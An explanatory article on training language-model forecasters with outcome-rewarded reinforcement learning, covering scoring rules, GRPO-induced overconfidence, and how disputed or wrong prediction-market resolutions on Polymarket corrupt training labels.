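# Training forecasting and outcome-rewarded models on wrong or contested resolutions

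## How a model learns to forecast from recorded outcomes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question about the future with a probability, such as a 20% chance that two governments will sign a treaty by June. Since 2025 several research groups have trained models to do this better through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a program assigns that answer a number (the reward), and an update makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. In outcome-rewarded training for forecasting, the program computes the reward by comparing the model's probability with the recorded result after the question has closed. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to write example answers or grade the reasoning, because events keep happening and somebody usually records how they turned out.

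The event outcome, *y*, is what happened in the world, judged by the plain meaning of the question. It is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The resolution, *z*, is the recorded answer. A training program can read only *z*. The resolver is the person, vote, data source or model that produces *z*.

### One question, from wording to reward

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) contains step-by-step records of a forecasting model answering questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 11 cents means the crowd estimates a probability of about 11%. One of the questions was "Will Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30?"

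That wording doesn't settle whether a phone call or a meeting between envoys would count. Resolution criteria, the rules attached to a question, are meant to settle such points. As the model restated them in its reasoning, Trump had to negotiate for the United States at an in-person, publicly acknowledged meeting, and talks with mediators did not count.

The model had a cutoff date of June 11, 2026, and a filter blocked material published later. Its estimate began at 0.15 and gradually fell to 0.08 while its searches returned old material about Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement. Then a search found an April 2026 Al Jazeera article about ongoing nuclear negotiations, and the estimate rose to 0.75. A summary of the article mentioned talks in Pakistan but no meeting with Trump present. The model submitted 0.20, and the rules contributed as much to that last drop as the news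 did. The market price was 0.11, and Claude Opus 4.5, an older model from Anthropic, submitted 0.35 on the same question.

After June 30 passed, somebody had to decide whether the answer was yes or no. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone may propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal becomes the resolution. An objector posts an equal bond, which opens a second round of proposals. A second objection sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a digital token. Disputed questions take four to six days to resolve. The platform can also clarify the rules after trading has begun, as long as it doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. Markets on short-term price moves skip this process because a price feed settles them.

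The Iran question resolved no, so *z* = 0. The squared gap between 0.20 and 0 is 0.04, and Afifi and colleagues define the reward as one minus that squared gap, which gives 0.96. This run was a test of the finished model; during training, the reward would have been used to adjust the model's parameters. The reward does not depend on the quality of the searches or the argument, so a model that never found the Al Jazeera article and answered 0.05 would have received a slightly higher reward.

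### Scores and calibration

The Brier score is (*f* − *z*)², where *f* is the model's stated probability of yes and *z* is the recorded answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better, so training programs maximize its negative. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the recorded answer, which is ln *f* for yes and ln(1 − *f*) for no. A forecast of 0.20 gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of −0.22 if the recorded answer is no, and 0.64 and −1.61 if it is yes.

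The Brier score and the log score penalize a confident forecast very differently when the recorded outcome contradicts it. If the recorded outcome is yes, lowering a forecast from 0.05 to 0.01 worsens the Brier score only from 0.90 to 0.98, but the log score falls from −3.0 to −4.6 and keeps falling without limit as the forecast approaches zero. For this reason, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, kept all forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, which stops the log score at about −6.9.

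Both scores are strictly proper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, give the formal condition: whatever the true distribution over outcomes, the expected score is best when the forecaster reports exactly that distribution, and any other report does worse. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If the event has probability *p* and the records are correct, the expected score of a forecast *f* is

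*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

When *p* = 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.0. The second term of the average loss, 0.21 here, comes from inherent uncertainty, the chance in the event itself, and no forecast can remove it.

Some plausible scoring rules do not encourage a forecaster to report the probability it believes. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and answer, a forecaster who thought an event 70% likely would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1.0, so it would do better to exaggerate. If the reward depended only on landing on the right side of 50%, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 would earn the same reward. Xu et al. (2026) note in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewarding correctness alone does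 not penalize overconfidence.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across many forecasts. As Xu et al. note, about 30% of events forecast at 0.7 should fail to happen. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins by probability and averages the gaps between the forecast and observed frequencies, weighting each bin by its size. If a model forecasts 0.2 on sixty questions and fifteen resolve yes, the gap is 0.05. If it forecasts 0.8 on forty others and twenty-six resolve yes, the gap is 0.15. The overall error is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

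A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In the test set of 965 news questions that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, 28.5% resolved yes. A program that answered 0.285 every time would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model did better, scoring 0.186, and the model they trained on the Brier score reached 0.165, because both assigned higher probabilities to likelier events.

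The comparison also shows that a proper reward determines the ideal forecast but not how close a model gets to it in training. All five rewards in the study have the same ideal forecast, yet the models differed after 200 training steps. Training on the log score gave the lowest calibration error (0.043, against 0.057 for the Brier score), while a rule that concentrates its weight on forecasts near 0.5 gave an error of 0.095. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small gaps may be luck.

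### GRPO, step by step

Most of these projects train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and its answers vary because language models choose their words partly at random. Each answer ends in a probability, which the program scores against the recorded result to get a reward. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. An update makes every word in the answers with a positive advantage more likely, including the reasoning, and every word in the other answers less likely. Standard versions of GRPO cap the size of each update and add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

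Suppose four answers to one question end in probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, the reward is the negative Brier score, and questions of this kind come out yes 20% of the time.

| Forecast | Advantage if recorded no | Advantage if recorded yes | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.115 | −0.285 | +0.035 | +0.43 |
| 0.20 | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.045 | +0.39 |
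| 0.30 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.23 |
| 0.60 | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.115 | −1.05 |

The update from any single question favours one of the extreme answers, 0.10 if the outcome was no and 0.60 if it was yes. Only the average update over many similar questions favours 0.20, the calibrated answer, so the model has to learn the probability from many outcomes.

The last column gives the results under the original form of GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division keeps updates at a steady size in mathematics, where an answer is simply right or wrong. In forecasting, it changes which forecast training favors, because 0.10 now has the highest average.

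Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explain why in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Subtracting the mean leaves the expected advantage correct up to a constant factor of (*G* − 1)/*G* for a group of *G* answers. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts it, because the spread of rewards in a group depends on the recorded answer. When forecasts cluster above 0.5, a no spreads their rewards more than a yes does, so the division weakens the update from a no relative to a yes, and the update from a no is the one that penalizes overconfidence. Ye and colleagues describe the result as a shift in the training target, from the true distribution to one in which each outcome's probability is divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

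With the Brier score and tightly clustered forecasts, the target odds equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model forecasts 0.7, training pulls the forecast toward 0.84. Once the forecast reaches 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and the process continues toward 1.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this runaway in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with a known rate of yes answers. Standard GRPO, here with a log-score reward, drove forecasts to the lowest available probability in every category with a rate below one half and to the highest in every category above it. The calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. Accuracy at a 50% threshold was 0.75 either way, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. They found the same pattern when they trained a small language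 model to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, with calibration errors of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The simulation's labels were drawn from the true probabilities, so the optimizer can make a trained forecaster overconfident even when no label is wrong.

### Ten thousand Polymarket questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had run into the problem a few months earlier on real questions, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and picked a random prediction date for each, between its opening and scheduled close. A search service supplied news headlines from before that date. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is small compared with the leading systems. It read the question and the headlines, reasoned in text and stated a probability.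 The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability received −1, the worst possible value.

Training used each question once, in chronological order. Repeated passes, though common in machine learning, caused severe overfitting here because on a second pass the model could use outcomes it had already learned.

Standard GRPO produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9%. Some events do deserve extreme forecasts, so the share alone doesn't measure error, but the transcripts leave little doubt that the model was overconfident. Asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press appearance with the French president, the model called it extremely unlikely and answered 0.000. Elsewhere it reasoned that "unless I'm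 missing something, the probability is 1." The paper's explanation, which agrees with the later theory, is that a confident forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and rescaling every group's rewards to the same spread hides how large the occasional loss is.

Removing the division also caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break down into fragments, so the team added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, a related algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline from the reward and does not divide.

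The held-out test set consisted of 1,265 Polymarket questions whose prediction dates came after the last resolution in the training set. It excluded questions that another model flagged as having headlines that gave away the answer.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
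| GRPO without the division, enlarged training set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, enlarged training set, ensemble of seven | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The headline figure of 0.190 comes from an ensemble of seven forecasts by a model that had also trained on about 100,000 synthetic questions. Because it reflects both the extra data and the averaging, 0.199 is a fairer measure of the effect of training on the 10,000 market questions. The ensemble closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market, a real gain for a small model, but market prices were still far more accurate than every model. A simulated strategy of one-share bets on every test question earned $52 on an outlay of $433, with most of the profit coming from markets priced between 40% and 60%.

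An automated system wrote the synthetic questions and supplied their answers, with no people involved. Software therefore resolved about ten of every eleven questions used to train the best-scoring model.

### Live questions and searching agents

The method spread quickly in 2026, with a shift toward automated resolvers and models that find their own evidence. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 training questions from news articles and had a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide the answers from later coverage. The trained model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models forecast up to 500 questions each evening. A program looked up the answers the following evening and assigned the rewards used for training. Over eight days,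 three small models generally improved in accuracy and calibration. On average, though, the program found no answer for about 36% of questions and discarded them, so the models learned only from events whose results appeared promptly and in a form the program could retrieve. Afifi and colleagues let their model search the web during training on 2,113 Polymarket questions and cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Ye and colleagues also included web search in training, and had their model forecast each event on several dates. Its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score that sums over all the options in a question.

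Progress on the harder question sets is more modest than the rankings suggest. On 265 questions whose outcomes the market had not priced as nearly certain, the model in *Do Your Own Research* scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Both did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which would have scored 0.250, and the market scored 0.189. Forecasting the same event on several dates also multiplies the effect of wrong answers. Ye and colleagues drew 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events, so a mistake in one recorded answer affects the reward for nearly four forecasts on average.

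### Noise in the event and noise in the record

These papers often describe their training signal as noisy, mostly referring to inherent uncertainty. An event with a 30% chance sometimes happens, and a forecaster who said 0.3 is then penalized for a good forecast. With a proper score and a large sample, these penalties average out and the honest probability scores best, as in the worked example. Label noise, meaning errors in the recorded answers, is different. Averaging is not guaranteed to correct it, because a model that sees enough wrong records will fit them as closely as right ones.

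Han and colleagues define their label as an indicator of whether the event actually occurs, but fill it with whatever their lookup program returns, so one symbol stands for both *y* and *z*. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues mention resolution errors in half a sentence, writing that such errors "introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals." They mean that the resolver never sees the forecasts, so the model cannot influence how questions are resolved. That is a sound reason to rule out one kind of failure, but it leaves open whether the errors lean in one direction, or whether a model could learn to predict them from a question's wording. Their pipeline discards examples that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence, which removes doubtful cases but not confident mistakes.

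People do dispute recorded outcomes. In June 2026, traders disputed a $120 million Polymarket contract on a "permanent" peace deal with Iran after an agreement that critics said included only a 60-day ceasefire, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*.

Suppose the resolver of the earlier Iran question had recorded yes by mistake. The forecast of 0.20 would have earned 0.36 instead of 0.96, which is less than the 0.55 that Afifi and colleagues' program gives a model for submitting nothing. In a training group, the update would have strengthened the reasoning behind the highest forecast. One such error among thousands of questions may do little. Whether the same is true of frequent errors, or of errors that cluster on certain topics, wordings or sources, depends on what the model learns from a wrong record.

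## What counts as a wrong resolution

A resolution is wrong when *z* differs from *y*. Deciding whether they differ takes judgment, because *y* depends on the plain meaning of a question, which people disagree about. The word "noise" also covers situations in which nobody made a mistake. It is useful to distinguish five situations, because a remedy for one can cause harm in another.

### Five situations that share a name

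Sometimes an unlikely event happens and the resolver correctly records it. The surprise comes from inherent uncertainty, and the label needs no repair. Deleting such records as suspicious would leave a data set in which events with a 5% chance never happen, and a model trained on it would learn to give them a probability of zero.

A factual error occurs when the resolver gets the answer wrong despite clear criteria and public evidence. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket question from March 2025, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The two governments had reached no qualifying agreement when somebody proposed yes. The settlement process accepted the proposal despite a challenge, so *y* = 0 and *z* = 1. The paper separates benign errors, such as a good-faith misreading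 of the rules, from deliberate manipulation, but both give a training program the same wrong value. More than half of the challenges in the paper's data concerned proposals that came too early. A challenge often means that somebody caught a mistake in time, so the number of disputes is a poor guide to the number of wrong records.

Resolvers can also get the facts right, follow the rules and still record something other than what happened. Suppose a question asks whether a company will launch a phone by June, and the rules count only phones listed in the company's online store. The phone goes on sale in shops in May and reaches the online store in July. The question resolves no under its rules, even though the phone launched by June in the ordinary sense. Whether that label is wrong depends on what the model is for. It is wrong if the model is meant to forecast the launch itself, but correct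 if a trader is using the model to predict what a contract will pay, since the payout depends on the recorded answer.

Some questions have no determinate answer, either because the question writer used a vague word and the facts were a borderline case, or because something happened that the writer never considered. In these cases *y* has no value, so it makes no sense to ask how often resolvers get such questions wrong. The fair response may be to annul (cancel) the question.

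Annulled questions usually drop out of the training set, as do questions whose answers nobody finds, such as the roughly 36% that the FutureWorld program discarded. These omissions can bias the training set even if every remaining label is correct. Events that happen tend to leave news reports, while events that don't happen often leave none, so a lookup program may find answers for a larger share of the yeses than of the noes. If 300 of 1,000 questions resolve yes, and the program finds answers for 90% of the yeses and 50% of the noes, it keeps 270 yeses and 350 noes. The share of yes rises from 30% to 44%, and a model that matches those records perfectly will forecast too high. If the program instead enters no whenever it finds nothing, it keeps all 1,000 questions but mislabels 30 yeses as noes.

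Real disputes seldom fit just one of these descriptions.

### Strategy's 32 bitcoin

Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) is known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether it would sell any by various dates. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* (2026) reproduces the rules of one of them. The contract resolves yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on June 30, 2026, and no otherwise. The main evidence is information from the company and the blockchain, supplemented by credible reporting.

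On June 1, 2026, Strategy (2026) disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million. Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm, described what followed in a client alert. The price of yes on Polymarket's May 31 contract jumped from about 10 cents to about 80. At 1 p.m. Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and yes fell below one cent within seconds. Two successive proposals to resolve the contract as no drew objections, so the question went to the token holders, who decided on no. Trading on the contract had totaled about $301 million.

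The case for yes is that the rules concern the date of the sale and do not require anyone to announce it by the deadline. The company's own filing, the kind of evidence the rules put first, dates the sale to May. One trader quoted in The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) wrote that "a filing date and a transaction date are different things." Polymarket can also write a publication deadline into its rules, as it did in its 2025 market on Volodymyr Zelenskyy's clothes, which required that the images be both taken and released within the period.

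The argument for resolving the market to no is that a market needs a definite closing time. At midnight on May 31, the public had no evidence of a sale. If later disclosures counted, a contract ending in May might have to stay open for months in case a filing turned up. Galaxy accepts that this argument can be made in good faith, but objects that the original rules contained no confirmation rule. Galaxy held yes shares and so had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check its objection against the rules. The need for a closing time is a good reason to write a confirmation rule before trading starts, but a weaker reason to add one after the event.

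By the plain meaning of the question, *y* = 1 and *z* = 0. The kind of error is harder to settle because it depends on Polymarket's note. If the note was a legitimate clarification, the literal criteria required a "no" resolution, which conflicted with the plain meaning. If it changed the rules, as Galaxy believes, the literal criteria and the plain meaning both required a "yes", and the voters misapplied the criteria. In either case, the error was not about the facts, since the sale was public knowledge by the time of the vote.

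The June 30 contract in the same series resolved yes without dispute. Together, the two labels imply that the sale happened in June, but the filing dates it to May.

### A "permanent" peace with Iran

To count as a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, 2026, an agreement between the United States and Iran had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or clearly signal a "lasting end to hostilities" (the rules' wording, as quoted by The Block). Temporary truces did not count. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that the contract also required an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation by both governments, and excluded statements of intent or progress.

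On June 14 Trump wrote that the deal was "now complete," and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" and committed the two sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Accounts differ on when it was signed. Calcalist gives the date as June 14, while the critics it interviewed say June 17, when Trump appeared to sign beside the French president. In *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 杨 reported that the formal signing was still to come, in Switzerland that Friday. While the token vote was still open, more than 99% of the voting power had backed yes, and yes became the final answer.

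Supporters of a yes resolution could point out that the rules concerned an agreement's content, and this one contained the word "permanent." Both governments had confirmed it in public, which made a signature unnecessary. Calcalist's report of later attacks by both sides does not undermine this argument, because the agreement could have been a peace deal when the parties made it even if it later collapsed.

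Supporters of a "no" resolution could answer that the parties had agreed only to a pause and a timetable, since they had 60 days left to negotiate and had not settled sanctions or Iran's nuclear program. Trump told reporters on June 17, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them." He said this after the deadline, but it is evidence of what the American side thought it had accepted two days earlier. If the signing was still to come, the announcements before June 15 were arguably statements of progress, which the rules excluded.

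The dispute looks most like a conflict between the letter of the criteria, which favors yes, and the plain meaning of the question, which favors no. Few people would describe a memorandum with a 60-day deadline for the real agreement as a permanent peace. But a reader who thinks "permanent peace deal" has no settled meaning would say the question has no determinate answer, and one who thinks the governments' announcements fell short of unequivocal confirmation would call the yes a factual error. All three readings are reasonable, and anyone checking the label has to choose one before assigning a value to *y*.

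### Zelenskyy's jacket

In February 2025 a reporter at the White House asked Zelenskyy why he wasn't wearing a suit. He replied that he would wear a *kostium* once the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* explains that the word can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit. Traders took him to mean a suit, and treated bets on whether he would wear one as bets on whether the war would end.

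Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the market's rules, under which it would resolve yes if anyone photographed or filmed Zelenskyy in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting." On June 24 he came to the NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and suit trousers, without a tie. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reports that most outlets covering his appearance called the outfit a suit.

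Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports how token holders voted on three proposals. In the first two votes, about 93% and 94% of the voting power went to "No Suit Yet." In the last, about 93% went to "No Suit." The market resolved no on July 8 after $242 million in trades.

The argument for yes depends on which source the market defers to. Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA token's community, wrote that the criteria do not depend on what the voter believes but "ask if the media believes it is a suit." Traders who argued for no said that the jacket was more stylized than an ordinary suit jacket and that the token holders had already ruled against a similar outfit from May. Consistency matters in a resolver, but the May ruling is a weaker precedent than it seems, because the May outfit had received little press coverage and the June one made headlines. Under a rule that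 defers to the press, the same clothes could be a no in May and a yes in June.

"Suit" is a vague word and this outfit is a borderline case, so the question may have no determinate answer by plain meaning. The rules named an authority to settle it, but the voters did not follow that authority. The vagueness makes the recorded "no" hard to call false, even though it looks like a poor application of the criteria, so the case fits two of the five descriptions.

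### Two world champions

Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi stopped the final of the 2024 World Blitz Championship after seven games and agreed to share the title, according to *World Blitz Championship*, a report by the chess federation FIDE. Chess.com's *Carlsen, Nepomniachtchi Agree To Share World Blitz Title, Ju Wins Women's* reports that no two players had ever shared an individual chess world championship before. Normally the tie-break continues until one player wins.

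Polymarket had a separate yes-or-no contract for each contender. Struct reproduces the rules of one contract, which pays yes if the player "wins" the championship and no otherwise. But *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) explains that only one contract in such a linked set can resolve yes. It cites this championship as a case where the recorded answer could not match the event, although it mistakenly describes Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi as winners of different sections. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that the price of the Nepomniachtchi contract fell to zero, which suggests that his contract resolved no and Carlsen's probably resolved yes.

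Both contracts should arguably resolve to yes, because the federation recognized both men as champions, or both to no, because winning a final means beating the other finalist and neither did. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura made a related objection to the players' decision, saying he knew of no precedent for setting out the rules of a contest and then suddenly going home (RNZ, 2025). Nothing in the chess supports resolving only one contract to yes, and the only defense for doing so is that traders bought into a set of contracts designed to pay one winner.

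If a co-champion counts as having won, the plain meaning of the question produces two yeses, which conflicts with the market's format. If "the winner" presupposes a single person, the question has no determinate answer. A half payment would fit a shared title better than a yes or a no. Polymarket's resolution system has such an option, since the last ballot on Zelenskyy's suit included "Unknown / 50-50." A training program that accepts only 0 and 1 would have to round a 50-50 label or drop it.

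The rules on cancellation also show how a question writer's choice can determine whether a label looks wrong or is missing. If FIDE had cancelled the tournament, Polymarket's contracts would have resolved no for every player, while Mantic's version of the question, *Who will win the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship?*, would have been annulled. Training records from Polymarket would then contain a zero for every player, and records from Mantic would contain no labels. Neither set would contain an error, but they would train a model differently, because only the zeros account for the chance that the tournament never takes place.

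Liu and colleagues observe that, under the protocol, the winning side of a final vote defines the correct outcome. By that definition, none of these rulings was wrong, *z* always equals *y*, and Polymarket's disputed questions have no label noise. That may be a workable way to settle bets, but it would give a forecasting model false labels, such as that Ukraine's mineral deal was made before April 2025.

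### Three patterns of error

Once somebody has fixed the values of *y*, they can ask how often *z* differs from them and on which questions. The simplest pattern is uniform error, where every record has the same probability *e* of being wrong, regardless of the question or the true answer. A clerk who swaps yes and no at random in one entry out of twenty would produce this pattern.

In the next pattern, the chance of error depends only on the true answer, so two numbers describe it. The false-yes rate *e0* is the probability that a true no is recorded as yes, and the false-no rate *e1* is the probability that a true yes is recorded as no. The lookup program that entered no whenever it found nothing had *e0* = 0 and *e1* = 0.10, because it recorded 30 of 300 true yeses as no and never recorded a true no as yes.

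Under question-dependent noise, both rates can vary with the question's topic, wording or source. They become functions, *e0*(*x*) and *e1*(*x*), where *x* stands for everything about the question. The table applies the three patterns to 1,000 questions, 300 of which have a true answer of yes, with rates chosen so that each pattern produces 50 errors.

| Pattern | Rates | False noes | False yeses |
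|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | *e* = 5% everywhere | 15 | 35 |
| Dependent on the true answer | *e1* = 12%, *e0* = 2% | 36 | 14 |
| Question-dependent | 50% on 100 vaguely worded questions (30 true yeses), 0% on the other 900 | 15 | 35 |

The top and bottom rows have identical totals, so even an exact count of both kinds of error would not distinguish them. But under the question-dependent pattern, 900 labels are correct and the other 100 are no more informative than coin tosses.

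Disputes over wording are question-dependent because the same rule can be harmless on one question and decisive on another. Suppose a resolver always requires confirmation by the deadline, as Polymarket's note did in the Strategy case. An event that happens in time but becomes public too late then becomes a false no. This will almost never affect a football match, which the public watches live, but it can easily affect a corporate sale, a secret negotiation or a data breach, especially in the last days before the deadline. The rule cannot produce a false yes. The Iran ruling, if it was wrong, was a false yes caused by a phrase in a document, so no single pair of false-yes and false-no rates describes both kinds of dispute.

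Wording errors also tend to repeat. Traders cited the ruling on Zelenskyy's May outfit as a reason to rule the same way in June. Galaxy reports that UMA voters rely on precedent and on the literal language of a market, and that they have never overturned one of Polymarket's clarifications. If so, voters will probably apply their decision about late disclosure to the next contract on a corporate filing. The features that produce these errors, such as a deadline attached to a slow-moving disclosure or the word "permanent," are in the question text that the model reads, whereas a clerk's random slip leaves no trace there.

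Errors would not cancel on a type of question where the rulings all lean one way, even if disputed questions across the whole data set went either way about equally often. The four disputes show no common direction, but they are four famous cases out of many and may not be representative.

### An upset or a mistake

Suppose a good forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and the question resolves yes. Either the event happened and the resolver recorded it correctly, which has probability *p*(1 − *e1*), or it didn't happen and the resolver made an error, which has probability (1 − *p*)*e0*. Here *p* is the chance of the event, and *e1* and *e0* are the resolver's error rates when the event does and doesn't happen. With *p* = 0.02 and both error rates at 2%, each expression equals 0.0196, so the yes is as likely to be wrong as correct. If the event had a 10% chance, a correct yes is more than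 five times as likely as a wrong one. If it had a 0.5% chance, a wrong yes is about four times as likely as a correct one.

The calculation needs *p* and the error rates, but the record contains only a single 1, whether the event happened or the resolver wrongly recorded a yes. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't distinguish these explanations. If 4% of a large group of similar questions resolve yes, perhaps 4% of the events happened and the resolver made no errors, or perhaps none happened and the resolver has a false-yes rate of 4%. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the record, such as a company's filing.

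A filter that removes surprising labels would have missed the error in the Strategy contract. Before the filing, traders put the chance of a sale at about 10%. The sale happened, but the recorded label was no, which matched what most traders expected. The same filter would have removed the label if it had correctly been recorded as yes.

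## Who decides outcomes and how often they err

The answers in forecasting data sets come mainly from platform staff, votes by token holders, news articles, and language models that search the web. Researchers have checked some of the language models' answers by hand, but on Polymarket they have counted disputes rather than errors.

### Platform staff

Employees decide the outcomes on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), each market's rules name an authoritative source in advance, such as a government statistics release or a league's official results, and an operations team checks the outcome against it. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. This process is quick and makes one company accountable, but traders have to trust that company, and its staff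 have to resolve every market.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, whose questions are also curated by people, has historically annulled about 8% of them. This annulment rate is not an error rate, and a platform that annuls its unclear questions may pass fewer wrong answers to a training program than one that always picks yes or no.

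Neither paper measures how often employees get an answer wrong. Kota uses Kalshi's rulings as the answer key for testing language models, so if an employee ruled incorrectly, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

### Token holders

Polymarket relies on people with money at stake, rather than employees, to decide outcomes. According to Polymarket's documentation, a proposer posts a bond, loses it if the answer is wrong or premature, and gets it back with a reward if the answer stands. If the answer is disputed and the proposer wins the vote, the proposer also receives half of the objector's bond. Before a vote, anyone may post evidence in UMA's online discussion channels for 24 to 48 hours. Voting then takes about two days. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists the possible answers: yes, no, "unknown," which pays each side half, and "too early,"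 which leaves the question open for a new proposal.

A few accounts propose most of the outcomes. On the newest version of Polymarket's contracts, one blockchain address made 66% of the proposals in September 2025 and 45% in November. Disputes came from a wider group, and 39 addresses filed the 64 disputes in November. One person can control several addresses, so the true concentration may be higher.

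Voting power is also concentrated, and Saguillo and colleagues note that large UMA holders can influence resolutions. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody reviews the vote afterwards. Once an outcome is clear, shares in the losing answer cost almost nothing, so a group able to swing the vote could buy them and collect a dollar for each.

Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko reconstructed Polymarket's use of UMA from blockchain records up to November 30, 2025, and found 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or 1.0%. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 in Polymarket's own data feed in late October 2025, or 0.4%. Kota cites a rate of about 1.5% of proposals. The figures differ partly because the second is a share of events and the others are shares of proposals. Nechepurenko's is the most dependable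 because it does not rely on Polymarket's feed, whose entries could be matched exactly to only 56% of the questions on the blockchain.

In the blockchain count, traders disputed 2.6% of proposals on one older version of the contracts and 0.3% on the newest. The newest version lets UMA limit who may propose, which could reduce mistakes, but Nechepurenko could not establish when the limits were in force. Its questions may also have been easier, or fewer people may have checked the answers. Dispute rates from 2025 may not hold today, because the market has grown quickly. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) draws on 2.37 million Polymarket markets up to September 2026, compared with the 185,550 questions in Nechepurenko's census.

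Most disputes end without a deciding vote. In Nechepurenko's data, 1,403 disputes led to a new round of proposals, and traders objected again only 253 times. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 vote results from UMA's published records through May 2026.

| Result of the vote | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

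A "too early" vote produces no label. Of the 1,531 votes that produced an answer, 54% were yes, 42% were no and 4% were unknown.

Some disputes correct a wrong answer before it becomes a label, and others challenge an answer that was right all along, so a 1% dispute rate does not mean that 1% of labels are wrong. Disputes do lead to wrong labels when the voters misjudge the question, as they did with Ukraine's mineral deal, but the table does not separate those votes from correct ones.

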